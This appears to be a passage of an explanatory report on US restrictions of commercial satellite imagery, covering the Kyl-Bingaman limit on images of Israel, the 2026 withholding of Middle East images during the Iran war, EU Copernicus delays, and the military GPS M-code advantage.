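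## Why did the special limit on images of Israel last so long?

Congress meant the limit on images of Israel to loosen as foreign images improved, but it could loosen only if officials checked what foreign companies were selling. They seldom did, and when they checked in 2018, they used a strict definition of what counted as available. Foreign companies began selling much sharper images of Israel in about 2012, yet the US government kept its limit at 2 metres until July 2020. The limit also has no default end date, unlike temporary conditions under the 2020 licensing rule.

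### What the law requires

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment is section 1064 of the defence authorisation act for 1997, headed *Prohibition on Collection and Release of Detailed Satellite Imagery Relating to Israel*. It allows American agencies to license private satellite images of Israel only if these are "no more detailed or precise" than images of Israel "available from commercial sources". It also sets the same condition for the government's release of its own images.

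The law limits American images of Israel to the sharpest resolution that customers can buy from foreign sources, rather than to a fixed figure. The Commerce Department has to find out what that resolution is. If the best foreign image on sale has a GSD of 1 metre, American companies may sell at 1 metre. If a foreign rival then starts selling at 0.5 metres, the American limit should change to 0.5 metres too. American companies therefore can't be the first to sell sharper images of Israel, as Ikonos was for other places.

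The department limited only the distribution of images. Licensed companies could photograph Israel at full sharpness, according to the August 2017 minutes of NOAA's advisory committee on commercial imaging, ACCRES (2017). They sold blurred copies and could keep the originals, so a looser limit could also let them release sharper versions of old images.

The amendment names only Israel, but in practice the limit also covered the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. The Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley write in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* that this was because no American government had recognised a Palestinian state.

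### Why Congress passed it

Israel was worried about American satellite images before President Clinton declassified the old spy photographs in 1995. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates applied to buy an imaging satellite from the American firm Litton/Itek. The State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. Two years later the American company Eyeglass announced a ground station in Riyadh that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed images of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying, Senator Jeff Bingaman and Representative Jon Kyl led a group of members of Congress who wrote to the commerce secretary about the danger to Israel. In May 1995 Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel.

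The declassified photographs went on sale in 1996. On 25 June Israel's most-read newspaper, *Yediot Aharonot*, printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the nuclear reactor at Dimona, on its front page. Kyl, by then a senator, introduced the amendment the next day.

Israeli officials had reportedly asked the Clinton administration for a fixed limit of 3 metres, but Congress tied the limit to the foreign market instead. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes this as a way to keep American companies competitive once foreign ones caught up.

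### How the limit became 2 metres

In November 1996 NOAA judged that American companies could sell 1-metre images of Israel, because Russia was already selling 2-metre images on film, which officials considered as good as 1-metre digital ones. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments reversed this judgment, concluding that 1-metre images were not "readily and reliably available", and set the limit at 2 metres. When Ikonos reached orbit the following year, its owner could sell 80-centimetre images of neighbouring Jordan but only 2-metre images of Israel, which have about a sixth as many pixels for the same area.

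In 2006 NOAA promised to review the foreign market at least once a year and publish the results in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It also wrote a stricter test into its regulations. Congress had written only "available", but NOAA would look for images "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources".

Zerbini and Fradley found no published results from these annual reviews, only a brief mention of one in 2007 that changed nothing. If NOAA skipped a review, the old limit stayed in force. In NOAA's defence, Zerbini and Fradley add that it never had the money or staff to keep up with the growing number of satellites.

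### What the Oxford researchers found

Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley worked for EAMENA, a project that records endangered archaeological sites in the Middle East and North Africa, mostly from free satellite images. In late 2016 EAMENA received money to train archaeologists from the Palestinian territories and five other countries in its methods. These methods relied on images with a resolution of about half a metre, so they were of little use where only 2-metre images were available.

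In March 2017 the two men spent two weeks gathering evidence about foreign suppliers. They listed the satellites that could take images sharper than 2 metres and mapped how much of the area each supplier's catalogue already covered.

| Satellites | Supplier | First launch | GSD of camera | GSD as sold | Area in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades | Airbus, Europe | December 2011 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
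| Kompsat-3 | SI Imaging Services, South Korea | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
| Deimos-2 | Deimos Imaging, Spain | June 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A | SI Imaging Services, South Korea | March 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |
| TripleSat | A British-Chinese venture | July 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly all of both |

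The figures for images as sold overstate their sharpness, because the other suppliers, like Airbus, used software to shrink the pixels. But even at 0.7 metres, a Pléiades image has about eight times as many pixels as a 2-metre image of the same area. Zerbini and Fradley argued that the American limit should have moved to 0.5 metres when Airbus began selling these images in 2012. Their case was strong, because two suppliers had complete coverage at that sharpness by 2017. The case for 0.4 metres was weaker then, because Kompsat-3A had photographed so little of the area.

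The law counts only commercial images, so satellites that took sharp images without selling them did not affect the limit. Turkey's Göktürk-2 did not count because it was a military satellite, although newspapers in 2011 had expected it to make the American limit obsolete.

Even companies that sold satellite images apparently didn't know what the law allowed. When the researchers tried to buy images from two American retailers, one refused to sell them Pléiades images of the Palestinian territories, then agreed after some unexplained checks. The other insisted that it couldn't sell Pléiades images of the area sharper than 2 metres, but offered the Korean images at 0.4 metres.

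### The dispute over "readily and consistently available"

Fradley recalls that he and Zerbini emailed NOAA in March 2017 to ask about a review and got no answer. That August, NOAA told its advisory committee, ACCRES, that a review was under way because two licensed companies had supplied evidence of sharper foreign images. The ACCRES minutes do not mention the Oxford work, which appeared in the journal *Space Policy* early in 2018. The University of Oxford's *Scientists call for 'open skies' imagery over Israel and Palestine* reported that NOAA staff had acknowledged that the research was important to their review.

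In October 2018 NOAA decided to keep the limit at 2 metres. Its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) acknowledged that foreign companies were taking sharper images of Israel. But it concluded that these were not readily and consistently available, because very few were for sale, customers had to apply for them, and the terms of sale often stopped buyers from passing them on.

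This reading has some merit, because a foreign seller that checks each customer can turn away a hostile one, which makes its images less available than images anyone can order. But NOAA was applying conditions that Congress had not written into the law. Limits on sharing are also normal in the industry. According to NPR, satellite companies generally charge different prices to view, download or publish an image. And NOAA did not publish how many sellers it approached or what they answered, so nobody could compare its results with the Oxford catalogue.

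Critics called the review circular. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* argued that NOAA's staff tried to buy sharp images as American customers and failed because of the limit they were reviewing. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* gives a similar account, in which NOAA anonymously contacted American retailers.

The critics misread the rule. Brothers, the NOAA analyst who ran the next review, explained that American retailers need no government licence and can sell foreign images of Israel without restriction. But a retailer that wrongly believed the limit applied to it would still have turned NOAA away, as one did with the Oxford researchers, so the critics could be right about what happened in 2018.

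NOAA also had a stricter criterion that it did not mention in its 2018 notice. If a foreign government restricted the sharpness of the satellite images its companies could sell, NOAA treated all images from those companies' satellites as not readily and consistently available. This could exclude a supplier that was selling images of Israel far sharper than 2 metres. The briefing by Brothers describes this criterion but does not name the countries it excluded.

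Al-Shabaka suspected that the Commerce Department and the Trump White House had wanted to keep the limit, but admitted that this was speculation. NOAA's strict criteria are enough to explain the result.

### The change in 2020

After the refusal, Fradley sought help from Al-Shabaka's staff in Washington. One of them, Mimi Kirk, began attending the advisory committee's meetings and asking his questions there. According to Fradley, she got an acknowledgement at the 4 June 2019 meeting that there would be another review in 2020. Zerbini died in July 2019. When Fradley contacted Sarah Brothers early in 2020, she was willing to discuss the details of their research.

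This time NOAA described its method. It contacted 16 satellite operators and retailers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave an unclear answer or none. NOAA obtained 12 free sample images and had each one analysed twice to measure its real resolution. The results were within 10 centimetres of the advertised figures, and the sharpest sample had a GSD of 0.4 metres. Brothers also counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that sold images sharper than 2 metres from satellites they operated.

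NOAA announced the new 0.4-metre limit on 25 June 2020. The Department of Commerce (2020) published it on 21 July, the day after the new licensing rule took effect, and applied the limit to old images as well as new ones.

According to SpaceNews, Brothers told the committee that foreign images had become easier to get since 2018, often through retailers. EAMENA rejects this explanation because Airbus had been selling its images since 2012 and Kompsat-3A had been in orbit since 2015. The retail market may have opened up between 2018 and 2020. But fewer than a third of the sellers NOAA contacted in 2020 said they offered such images, and NOAA accepted this as ready and consistent availability. The government was loosening its licensing rules in general at the time, and NOAA probably interpreted its own phrase less strictly than in 2018.

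The change came about eight years after Airbus began selling its images. DigitalGlobe had waited only 13 months for its looser general cap, but it had a lot of money at stake and the support of the intelligence agencies. Zerbini and Fradley thought American companies had little to earn from a looser limit over Israel and risked annoying the administration by asking for one. The people who most wanted sharper images were researchers and campaigners, who had much less influence over NOAA.

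### Archaeology, human rights and public maps

Zerbini and Fradley give the clearest illustration of what the limit hid by comparing two images of one archaeological site in the Palestinian territories. In a DigitalGlobe image from August 2013, blurred for sale, the ground looks undisturbed. An Airbus image taken twelve weeks later shows scattered circular pits, probably dug by looters seeking antiquities to sell. The two researchers also hoped to use sharper images to survey an Israeli army firing zone in the Judean Desert that archaeologists had never investigated.

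Researchers could buy the foreign images, but these went back only to 2012. To study earlier changes, they had to rely mainly on American archives. This made the older images covered by the 2020 decision especially valuable, provided that companies still had the originals and chose to release them.

The decision also affected the oldest pictures, which the KH-7 spy satellites took in the 1960s with a resolution of 0.6 metres at best. At least a hundred of those that show Israel were still secret in 2018 because of the amendment's second part. With a limit of 0.4 metres, the amendment should no longer prevent their release, but it does not require the government to release them.

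For human rights groups, the limit mattered most in Gaza, where investigators often could not go. Zerbini and Fradley think the limit was the most likely reason Human Rights Watch could not use sharp images of Gaza in its reports. Al-Shabaka argued that blurred images made it harder to measure the damage from the wars of 2008–09, 2012 and 2014. The effect was probably weaker by 2014, when the United Nations' satellite analysts studied the damage in Gaza using images from Pléiades, which was not yet in orbit during the 2008–09 war.

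The public mostly saw the limit's effects through free map services. In about 2001, the forerunner of Google Earth showed Israel and the Palestinian territories at a resolution of only 10 to 20 metres. Google improved this to about 2 metres in 2007, but later showed neighbouring countries at about half a metre. When it added new Airbus images of Israel's borders with Jordan and Egypt in 2016, it blurred the Israeli side exactly up to the border.

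Google probably had no legal duty to do this, because the limit applies to licensed satellite operators and Airbus was free to sell the originals. A strip about 1.5 kilometres wide near the Lebanese border also stayed sharp, as did about 175 square kilometres of the West Bank. Zerbini and Fradley suggest that Google left these gaps as a quiet protest against the limit, at least in the West Bank, which the amendment does not mention. They offer no evidence from Google, and carelessness could also explain the northern strip.

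Free images of Gaza remained scarce after the limit changed. EAMENA counted 12 images of Gaza City added to Google Earth since 2004. Four were sharp, and those four were all added after the 2020 decision. It counted 93 sharp images of the old city of Sana'a in Yemen over the same period. Google does not explain how it chooses its updates, so the amendment can't account for the whole difference. But while the limit was 2 metres, Google had little reason to keep adding blurred pictures.

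### Israel's security argument

Israeli officials were unhappy with the change in 2020. "We would always prefer to be photographed at the lowest resolution possible," said Amnon Harari, the head of Israel's space programmes, according to NPR. Some of Israel's nearby enemies have no satellites of their own, and a recent, sharp picture of an air base could help them choose a target or see whether a rocket had hit it.

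Critics reply that Israel undermined this argument because its national mapping agency put good images of the country online, as the University of Oxford noted. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a government that publishes its own images can leave out sensitive places and choose how old the images are, but it has no such control over what an American company sells.

Foreign competition is a better objection. Brothers wrote that the amendment worked as long as the United States licensed most of the world's imaging satellites. Before 2012 it probably did keep sharp images from many buyers. After that, buyers whom American companies had to refuse could try Airbus or the Korean supplier. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite images at the Middlebury Institute, told NPR that people can almost always get a picture of any place if they find the right provider, which may be Chinese.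 Hamas could also seek images from Iran, which has launched its own imaging satellites.

The limit may still have delayed an enemy somewhat, since seven of the 16 sellers that NOAA approached in 2020 did not offer sharp images of Israel. But this benefit was small compared with the harm to researchers and aid organisations, especially when a hostile state could get round the limit.

### From the Gaza war to late 2026

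When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, two months after NOAA lifted many other restrictions, American companies still could not sell images of Israel and Gaza sharper than 0.4 metres. But the limit made less difference than before. Matt Korda told NPR that there was no longer a huge gap between available images of Israel and of the United States, and Lewis found sharp images of Gaza about as easy to get as before the war.

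Radar companies lost more. Umbra can sell 16-centimetre radar images of other places but has to coarsen those of Israel to 40 centimetres, which leaves less than a sixth as many resolution cells. The limit applies to every kind of sensor, but NOAA's 2020 review surveyed only satellites with ordinary cameras. It did not report whether foreign companies that sold sharper radar images of other places also offered them for Israel.

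The limit also affected images of places it wasn't meant to cover. Joe Morrison of Umbra told Payload that if even a corner of an image of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt included Israel, his company applied the limit to the whole image. He said there was "absolutely no upside to testing the limits of this thing."

Morrison also said that American companies could ask NOAA for a new limit if a foreign company published images of Israel at 30 centimetres. According to EAMENA, this had already happened. Airbus launched its Pléiades Neo satellites in 2021, and they were taking images of Israel and the Palestinian territories at 30 centimetres, with almost 1.8 times as many pixels for the same area as the American limit allows. EAMENA wrote, in or after December 2023, that NOAA was unwilling to reconsider the limit.

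The Commerce Department promised in 2020 to review its finding routinely, but it does not appear to have published a new one since. The Code of Federal Regulations still ties every licence, for radar as well as cameras, to the most recent published figure, so the limit still appears to be 0.4 metres in late 2026. It does not require companies to withhold coarser images of Israel. In this it differs from the Trump administration's pressure on companies to withhold images of Middle Eastern conflict zones, which *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described in November 2026.

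## Can the government still withhold commercial images?

By 2026 the US government had lifted most of its limits on the sharpness of commercial satellite images, but it had other ways to keep images from the public. It could order a company to withhold them, buy them all itself, stop sharing those it had already bought, or ask the company not to release them. During the 2026 war with Iran it chose to ask, and Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, withheld nearly four months of images of the Middle East.

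### Shutter control

Shutter control is the government's power to order a licensed satellite company to temporarily stop taking or selling images of an area. The satellite can keep working. New Space Economy's *censorship and commercial earth observation* (2026) explains that an order can restrict only the distribution of images, and only for certain areas or customers.

The government has never formally used this power, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Blind Spots* (2026). The rules require any restriction to cover the "smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary". The 2020 licensing rule also exempts Tier 1 satellites, so in early 2023 an order could have applied to only about a quarter of the licences.

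The Constitution is a weaker check. American courts rarely let the government stop a newspaper from publishing something, but a shutter control order goes to the satellite company, so the newspaper never gets the picture. CJR considers such orders largely safe from press-freedom challenges. No court has ruled on the question because the government has never issued a shutter control order.

### Buying up the images

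In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take high-resolution images of the country. The Pentagon bought all of the satellite's available tasking (the right to decide what it photographs), so journalists could not order new pictures of the war.

To withhold images by buying them, the government needs the company's consent and money that Congress has approved. Officials don't have to show that the images are dangerous or keep the restriction short, and a company paid in full has little reason to object.

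The Pentagon could keep commercial images off the market in 2001 by buying them, because there was only one seller. Planet alone now has more than 200 satellites, and foreign companies such as Airbus also sell sharp images. To do the same today, the Pentagon would have to pay many companies in several countries, and Chinese ones would probably refuse.

### Images the government already owns

US agencies buy commercial images and share some of them with allies. In March 2025, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that US agencies had bought from American companies.

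The licensing rule did not apply, because the government was acting as a customer that had stopped sharing images it had bought. Legally, it was limited only by its contracts and anything it had promised Ukraine. The suspension did not itself forbid companies from selling to Ukraine directly, so it was narrower than shutter control. But it showed other governments the risk of depending on American images. CJR reports that Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe, afterward saw more interest from countries that wanted their own satellite systems.

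### Asking the companies

An informal request has none of the limits that apply to a shutter control order. Officials can ask companies, including those in Tier 1, to withhold images of any area for any length of time. A company is free to refuse, but it has no formal decision to appeal.

Refusing a government request to withhold images could be expensive for these companies. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer who uses satellite images to study conflicts, explains that they take the government's wishes seriously because it is their biggest customer. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than 50 percent in 2025.

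A court could intervene if officials threatened a company to make it suppress images, but someone would have to prove the threat. The company knows what officials said, but suing could put its government contracts at risk. Its other customers have more reason to sue but usually know much less about what was said.

Companies had restricted images of war zones before 2026. Planet and Vantor, then called Maxar, limited or delayed images of Gaza and the surrounding region after the war there began in October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory because it feared Russia would exploit them. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 restrictions were "business as usual", except that the public knew about them. However, the 2026 restrictions lasted much longer and covered a much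 larger area than earlier ones.

### From four days to an indefinite hold

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk.

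Images also revealed American losses. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike.

On 6 March Planet announced that it would delay new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it told customers that it was extending the delay to fourteen days and adding all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside the government, but a spokesperson said that no government had required the change. "It is Planet's decision," the spokesperson said, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

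On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" of images of the region. Planet agreed and expected to keep the policy until the conflict ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would still release images case by case when the need was urgent or release was in the public interest.

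The hold covered images taken from 9 March onward. Under the fourteen-day delay, Planet should have released those taken up to about 21 March by 4 April, so the new policy also withdrew nearly two weeks of images that were due out.

Planet's satellites kept photographing the region. According to SatNews, the company still received the images, but its software hid them from users, who saw a notice that Planet had withheld the data. SatNews calls this shutter control, but Planet's email describes a voluntary request, and there is no sign of a formal order.

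Planet had said that the request went to all providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor later told CJR that it had received no "explicit requests", a narrower denial that does not rule out a hint. The government may also not have needed to ask. Vantor had limited images of American bases for years, according to CBS News, and by March it was restricting who could order new pictures or buy old ones of parts of the Middle East.

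Other companies seem to have acted similarly. In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, Christoph Koettl, a visual investigator at the New York Times, writes that five American providers cut off high-resolution images of Iran and its neighbours shortly after the war began. He says this applied to customers who regularly publish images, such as news outlets and think tanks.

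### What happened between July and December

A ceasefire began on 8 April, four days after Planet's announcement, but the hold lasted almost three more months. In early July Planet reopened its archive. According to a report on an Israeli news site, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), customers regained access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which show damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites.

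The ceasefire collapsed within days. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that American strikes resumed on 7 July, while Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images* (2026) says the ceasefire ended on 8 July. On 9 July the Israeli outlet MigNews still described access to commercial images as tightly controlled, but it relied on an investigation that may have covered the months before the archive reopened.

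The best evidence for the autumn comes from Apollo Mapping, an American company that resells images from several suppliers. On 6 October its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that for six months they might have been unable to get high-resolution images of the Middle East, and even of some places in Europe and North America. It added that these "no-go security zones" had shrunk significantly in recent weeks as tensions eased. The company wanted customers to return, so it may have been optimistic, but it had to know which images it could deliver.

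Planet was also releasing some new pictures. Abdel-Ghani illustrates an article with Planet's image of an airport in Saudi Arabia, taken on 18 September.

In November, however, Ballinger and Toombs described a blackout that had lasted much of the year. By then the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to Abdel-Ghani's summary of their work. On 30 November, Euronews reported in *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) that Planet was limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request.

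These accounts are compatible if the July release covered mainly old images. Planet could open its archive and still delay or withhold new pictures, especially once the strikes had resumed. The restricted areas shrank by October but did not disappear. None of these accounts gives a date for a new government request after July, so the restrictions described in November may be left over from the April policy or may have been imposed later.

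The December reports are not new evidence that the restrictions were still in force that month if their only source was a New York Times video from November. On 2 December the Israeli site NEWSru wrote that commercial companies were restricting images of the region, and credited the New York Times without naming an article. The most likely source is the Opinion video by Ballinger and Toombs, which the newspaper published on 11 November and which covers much of the same material. The newspaper may also have published a separate news report at the end of November, since Euronews took up the subject at almost the same time.

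### Did the hold protect troops?

Iran was attacking American bases in several Gulf states, and recent images could help it choose targets and see whether its missiles had hit. In January 2020, after Iranian missiles struck al-Asad Air Base in Iraq, Planet released images taken within hours of the attack. Anyone, including Iran, could use them to judge how accurate the missiles had been.

A short delay removes much of this risk, because troops and vehicles move. The government required a 24-hour delay for half-metre images in 2000 for the same reason. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" but that he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did.

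Lair's argument is weaker for buildings and radar stations, which don't move. A picture of a destroyed radar is still useful to an enemy after two weeks if nobody has replaced it. But Iran had images of these places from other sources, so withholding American images indefinitely could have done little to protect them.

According to CJR, there is no evidence that Iran used images from any American company. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran could be getting commercial images, possibly through other U.S. adversaries. The Pentagon would probably keep any proof secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule this out. But the government never published a reason for asking companies to give up sales and the public to give up information. The Pentagon told Reuters that it doesn't comment on intelligence matters, and the Commerce Department and NOAA declined to comment to CJR.

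The evidence that Iran used Chinese images is stronger. Several news organisations reported in the spring that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. The Financial Times reported that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had published detailed images of American military activity.

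At first, nobody outside the government could tell how much this helped Iran. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, said it could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese images to guide its operations. By September there was a report that Iran had used Chinese satellite information in a deadly attack in Jordan, and Senator Elissa Slotkin urged Trump to raise it with China's president, according to CBS News' *Slotkin urges Trump to press Xi*.

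### Did it hide damage and civilian deaths?

Critics suspect the administration wanted to avoid embarrassment. Lair guessed the indefinite hold was a response to what satellite images had revealed about the war. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite group Common Space, said the policy was "more about restricting our own view of what's going on".

Images had contradicted officials. Trump denied that the United States had hit the school in Minab, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." By early April, news organisations were reporting that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. Satellite images also showed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged.

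The timing fits both explanations. Planet announced its first delay four days after CNN published the picture from Kuwait, while journalists were investigating the school strike. But Iran also attacked American bases that week, which would have worried any company that sold pictures of them.

Security therefore easily explains Planet's first two delays, but it explains the later restrictions less well. The indefinite hold continued through three months of ceasefire, when fewer American troops were in immediate danger, although the ceasefire was shaky and later failed. By November the restrictions also covered parts of Gaza and Lebanon, where US forces were not officially stationed. Planet had said that it also wanted to protect allied forces, which could include Israel's, but Israel's operations there had caused much of the civilian damage that researchers were trying to record.

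Koettl's account of who lost access can also be read in two ways. Cutting off publishers protects troops, because Iran can see anything a newspaper prints, and it has little effect on other customers. But it removes the pictures that the public would have seen.

The July release is the best evidence against a plan to hide the damage permanently. Once Planet opened its archive, researchers could look for damage to schools, homes and bases as well as to Iranian missile sites. However, late images are less useful to journalists. Benjamin Strick, who investigates conflicts using public sources, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still disagree about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that his team has to qualify its findings more carefully without recent images.

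The public record doesn't show what officials intended. But the hold made it harder to check American claims during the war, and it lasted longer and covered more than protecting troops clearly required. A formal order would at least have had to satisfy the rule limiting it to the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

### What journalists used instead

Journalists lost their most convenient source but found others. CJR gives these examples from the spring:

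| Substitute | What journalists used it for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's high-resolution satellites | Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran | Hundreds of dollars for a single image |
| The European Union's free Copernicus images | Destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, tankers and a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island | Too coarse to show people or vehicles |
| Radar data from Sentinel-1, a Copernicus satellite | Damaged buildings across Iran and the Gulf | Can't show what weapon hit a building |
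| Images released by Iran | Damage to American bases | Iran chose what to release |

Iran published pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes on sites that the United States and its partners controlled. Washington Post reporters overlaid them with the last available Planet images and with newer but coarser ones from Copernicus, and found no sign of forgery. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures did not show.

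The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the public had been told. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said his team would normally have used current American images. The hold left American journalists relying on an enemy government to learn what had happened to American bases, and it did not hide the damage from Iran, which had photographed it.

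Copernicus was a good substitute for some purposes. Its Sentinel-2 satellites have a GSD of 10 metres at best, so one pixel covers 100 square metres, about twelve times the area of an ordinary car. That resolution is enough to see a town in ruins or a large oil spill. Researchers at Oregon State University used Sentinel-1's radar data to estimate how many buildings an earthquake in Venezuela had damaged.

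Other work needs much sharper images. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) repeats two examples from Joseph Clark, a journalist at The Economist. One is the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, where high-resolution images showed traces of blood on the streets. The other is counting the people crowded around aid points in Gaza. In a Copernicus image, the blood and the crowds would be at most a few blurred pixels.

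European companies gained customers. In SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*, one person in the industry called the sudden loss of American images "a shock for everybody". Some experts told CJR that buyers might stay with foreign suppliers after the war. Greer's group wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid organisations from a country outside American control, but it still has to find such a country and raise the money.

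### The delay to European images

The United States also tried to restrict Copernicus images, the main free substitute. On 26 May, during the ceasefire, it sent the European Union a diplomatic note asking it to delay their release, and the EU agreed 48 days later. Under Council Decision 2026/1716, the European Commission must hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours after collection, according to Malagis' *eu imposes 24 hour delay on copernicus sentinel data*. The area includes shipping lanes to and from the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran and the United States were fighting to control.

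A day's delay matters little for measuring damage to a town, but for tracking ships it turns the image into "a record of what happened yesterday" (Geoawesome, *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*). The delay affects shipping companies and journalists as well as Iranian commanders. Still, the security case for it is easier to accept than the one for Planet's indefinite hold, because ships move and the delay is short.

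The EU was also more open. It published its decision in its official journal the next day, specifying the area and satellites affected and the length of the delay, so people could see what they were losing and criticise the decision. The US government published nothing comparable about its request to American companies.

Even so, the delays may have extended beyond the area covered by the July decision. On 6 November, Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that the EU had confirmed restrictions on its images, and that an investigation had found a 24-hour delay over Gaza and the West Bank, about 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf of Oman.

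China had no reason to agree to such a request. Ballinger points out that companies from all over the world now operate thousands of small satellites, so Iran can get the images it wants from Chinese ones whatever the United States does. The hold was aimed at Iran, but it also reduced customers' trust in American companies.

### The plan to regulate satellite companies

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating satellite companies that hold government contracts, according to Abdel-Ghani. NEWSru reports that the plan would cover the whole commercial imaging industry but focus on the government's regular suppliers. Supporters expect the plan to give the authorities tighter control over what these companies sell worldwide.

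The committee's request is not legally binding, and neither account describes what the plan would contain. But if the plan works through contracts, it could avoid most of the limits in the 2020 licensing rule. The government might require any company that sells to it to withhold images on demand, even images from Tier 1 satellites, which are exempt from shutter control orders. A company could decline the contract, but the government is usually its biggest customer, and few companies could easily give that up.

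Such a plan would give the government's requests a written basis, which might make them easier to challenge and to report on. It would not restrict images from foreign suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide images of the same areas, according to NEWSru.

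## What advantage did the government keep?

The US government kept an advantage in both technologies after it lifted the public limits. Military GPS is no longer much more accurate than the civilian service, but its signals are harder to fake and, with the newest equipment, harder to jam. Classified satellites probably still take sharper pictures than any company sells. That lead has shrunk, though, and the government now buys commercial images partly to save its own satellites for the hardest jobs.

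### The end of the accuracy gap

After SA was turned off, most of the military's remaining accuracy advantage came from using two frequencies. Civilians can now use two as well, because newer satellites broadcast open codes on more than one frequency.

The Pentagon has also become less demanding about accuracy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that a new receiver card for aircraft and ships missed the military's joint accuracy target for aircraft. Officials asked to lower the target to the one used for the previous generation of encrypted receivers, and the Pentagon agreed. "It turned out we didn't actually need something better," said Colonel Jameson Locklear, who manages the programme, in Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026).

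The encrypted signals still protect military users from spoofing. But an enemy can jam GPS without a key by transmitting noise on the same frequency.

### How M-code resists jamming

GPS signals are easy to drown out because they come from so far away. A simple antenna on the ground collects only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts from the open code. A one-watt jammer 100 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight, would deliver more than a hundred times as much. A receiver can pick out a signal weaker than the noise by matching it against its own copy of the code, but a strong enough jammer prevents this.

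The Pentagon began developing a new encrypted signal, M-code, in 1999 because it feared that enemies could jam or spoof the existing ones. In 2005, the Air Force launched the first satellite able to send it.

M-code uses a different part of the radio band from the open code. Most of the open code's power lies within 1 megahertz of a central frequency of about 1,575 megahertz. The older encrypted code spreads over about 10 megahertz on each side but is strongest at the same centre. M-code has almost no power there. Most of its power lies in two bands, about 5 to 15 megahertz above and below the centre.

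This separation also lets satellites send M-code at higher power without interfering much with civilian receivers. A jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if M-code arrives 100 times stronger, the same jammer has to be ten times closer to block it and can cover only a hundredth of the area.

The Space Force plans to use a new series of satellites, GPS IIIF, to concentrate M-code power on one region at a time, a capability it calls Regional Military Protection. The first launch is planned for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. But according to GAO, the Air Force expects the full capability to come too late for the forces that need it, and told the Space Force in March 2025 to look for alternatives.

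### How regional denial spares military users

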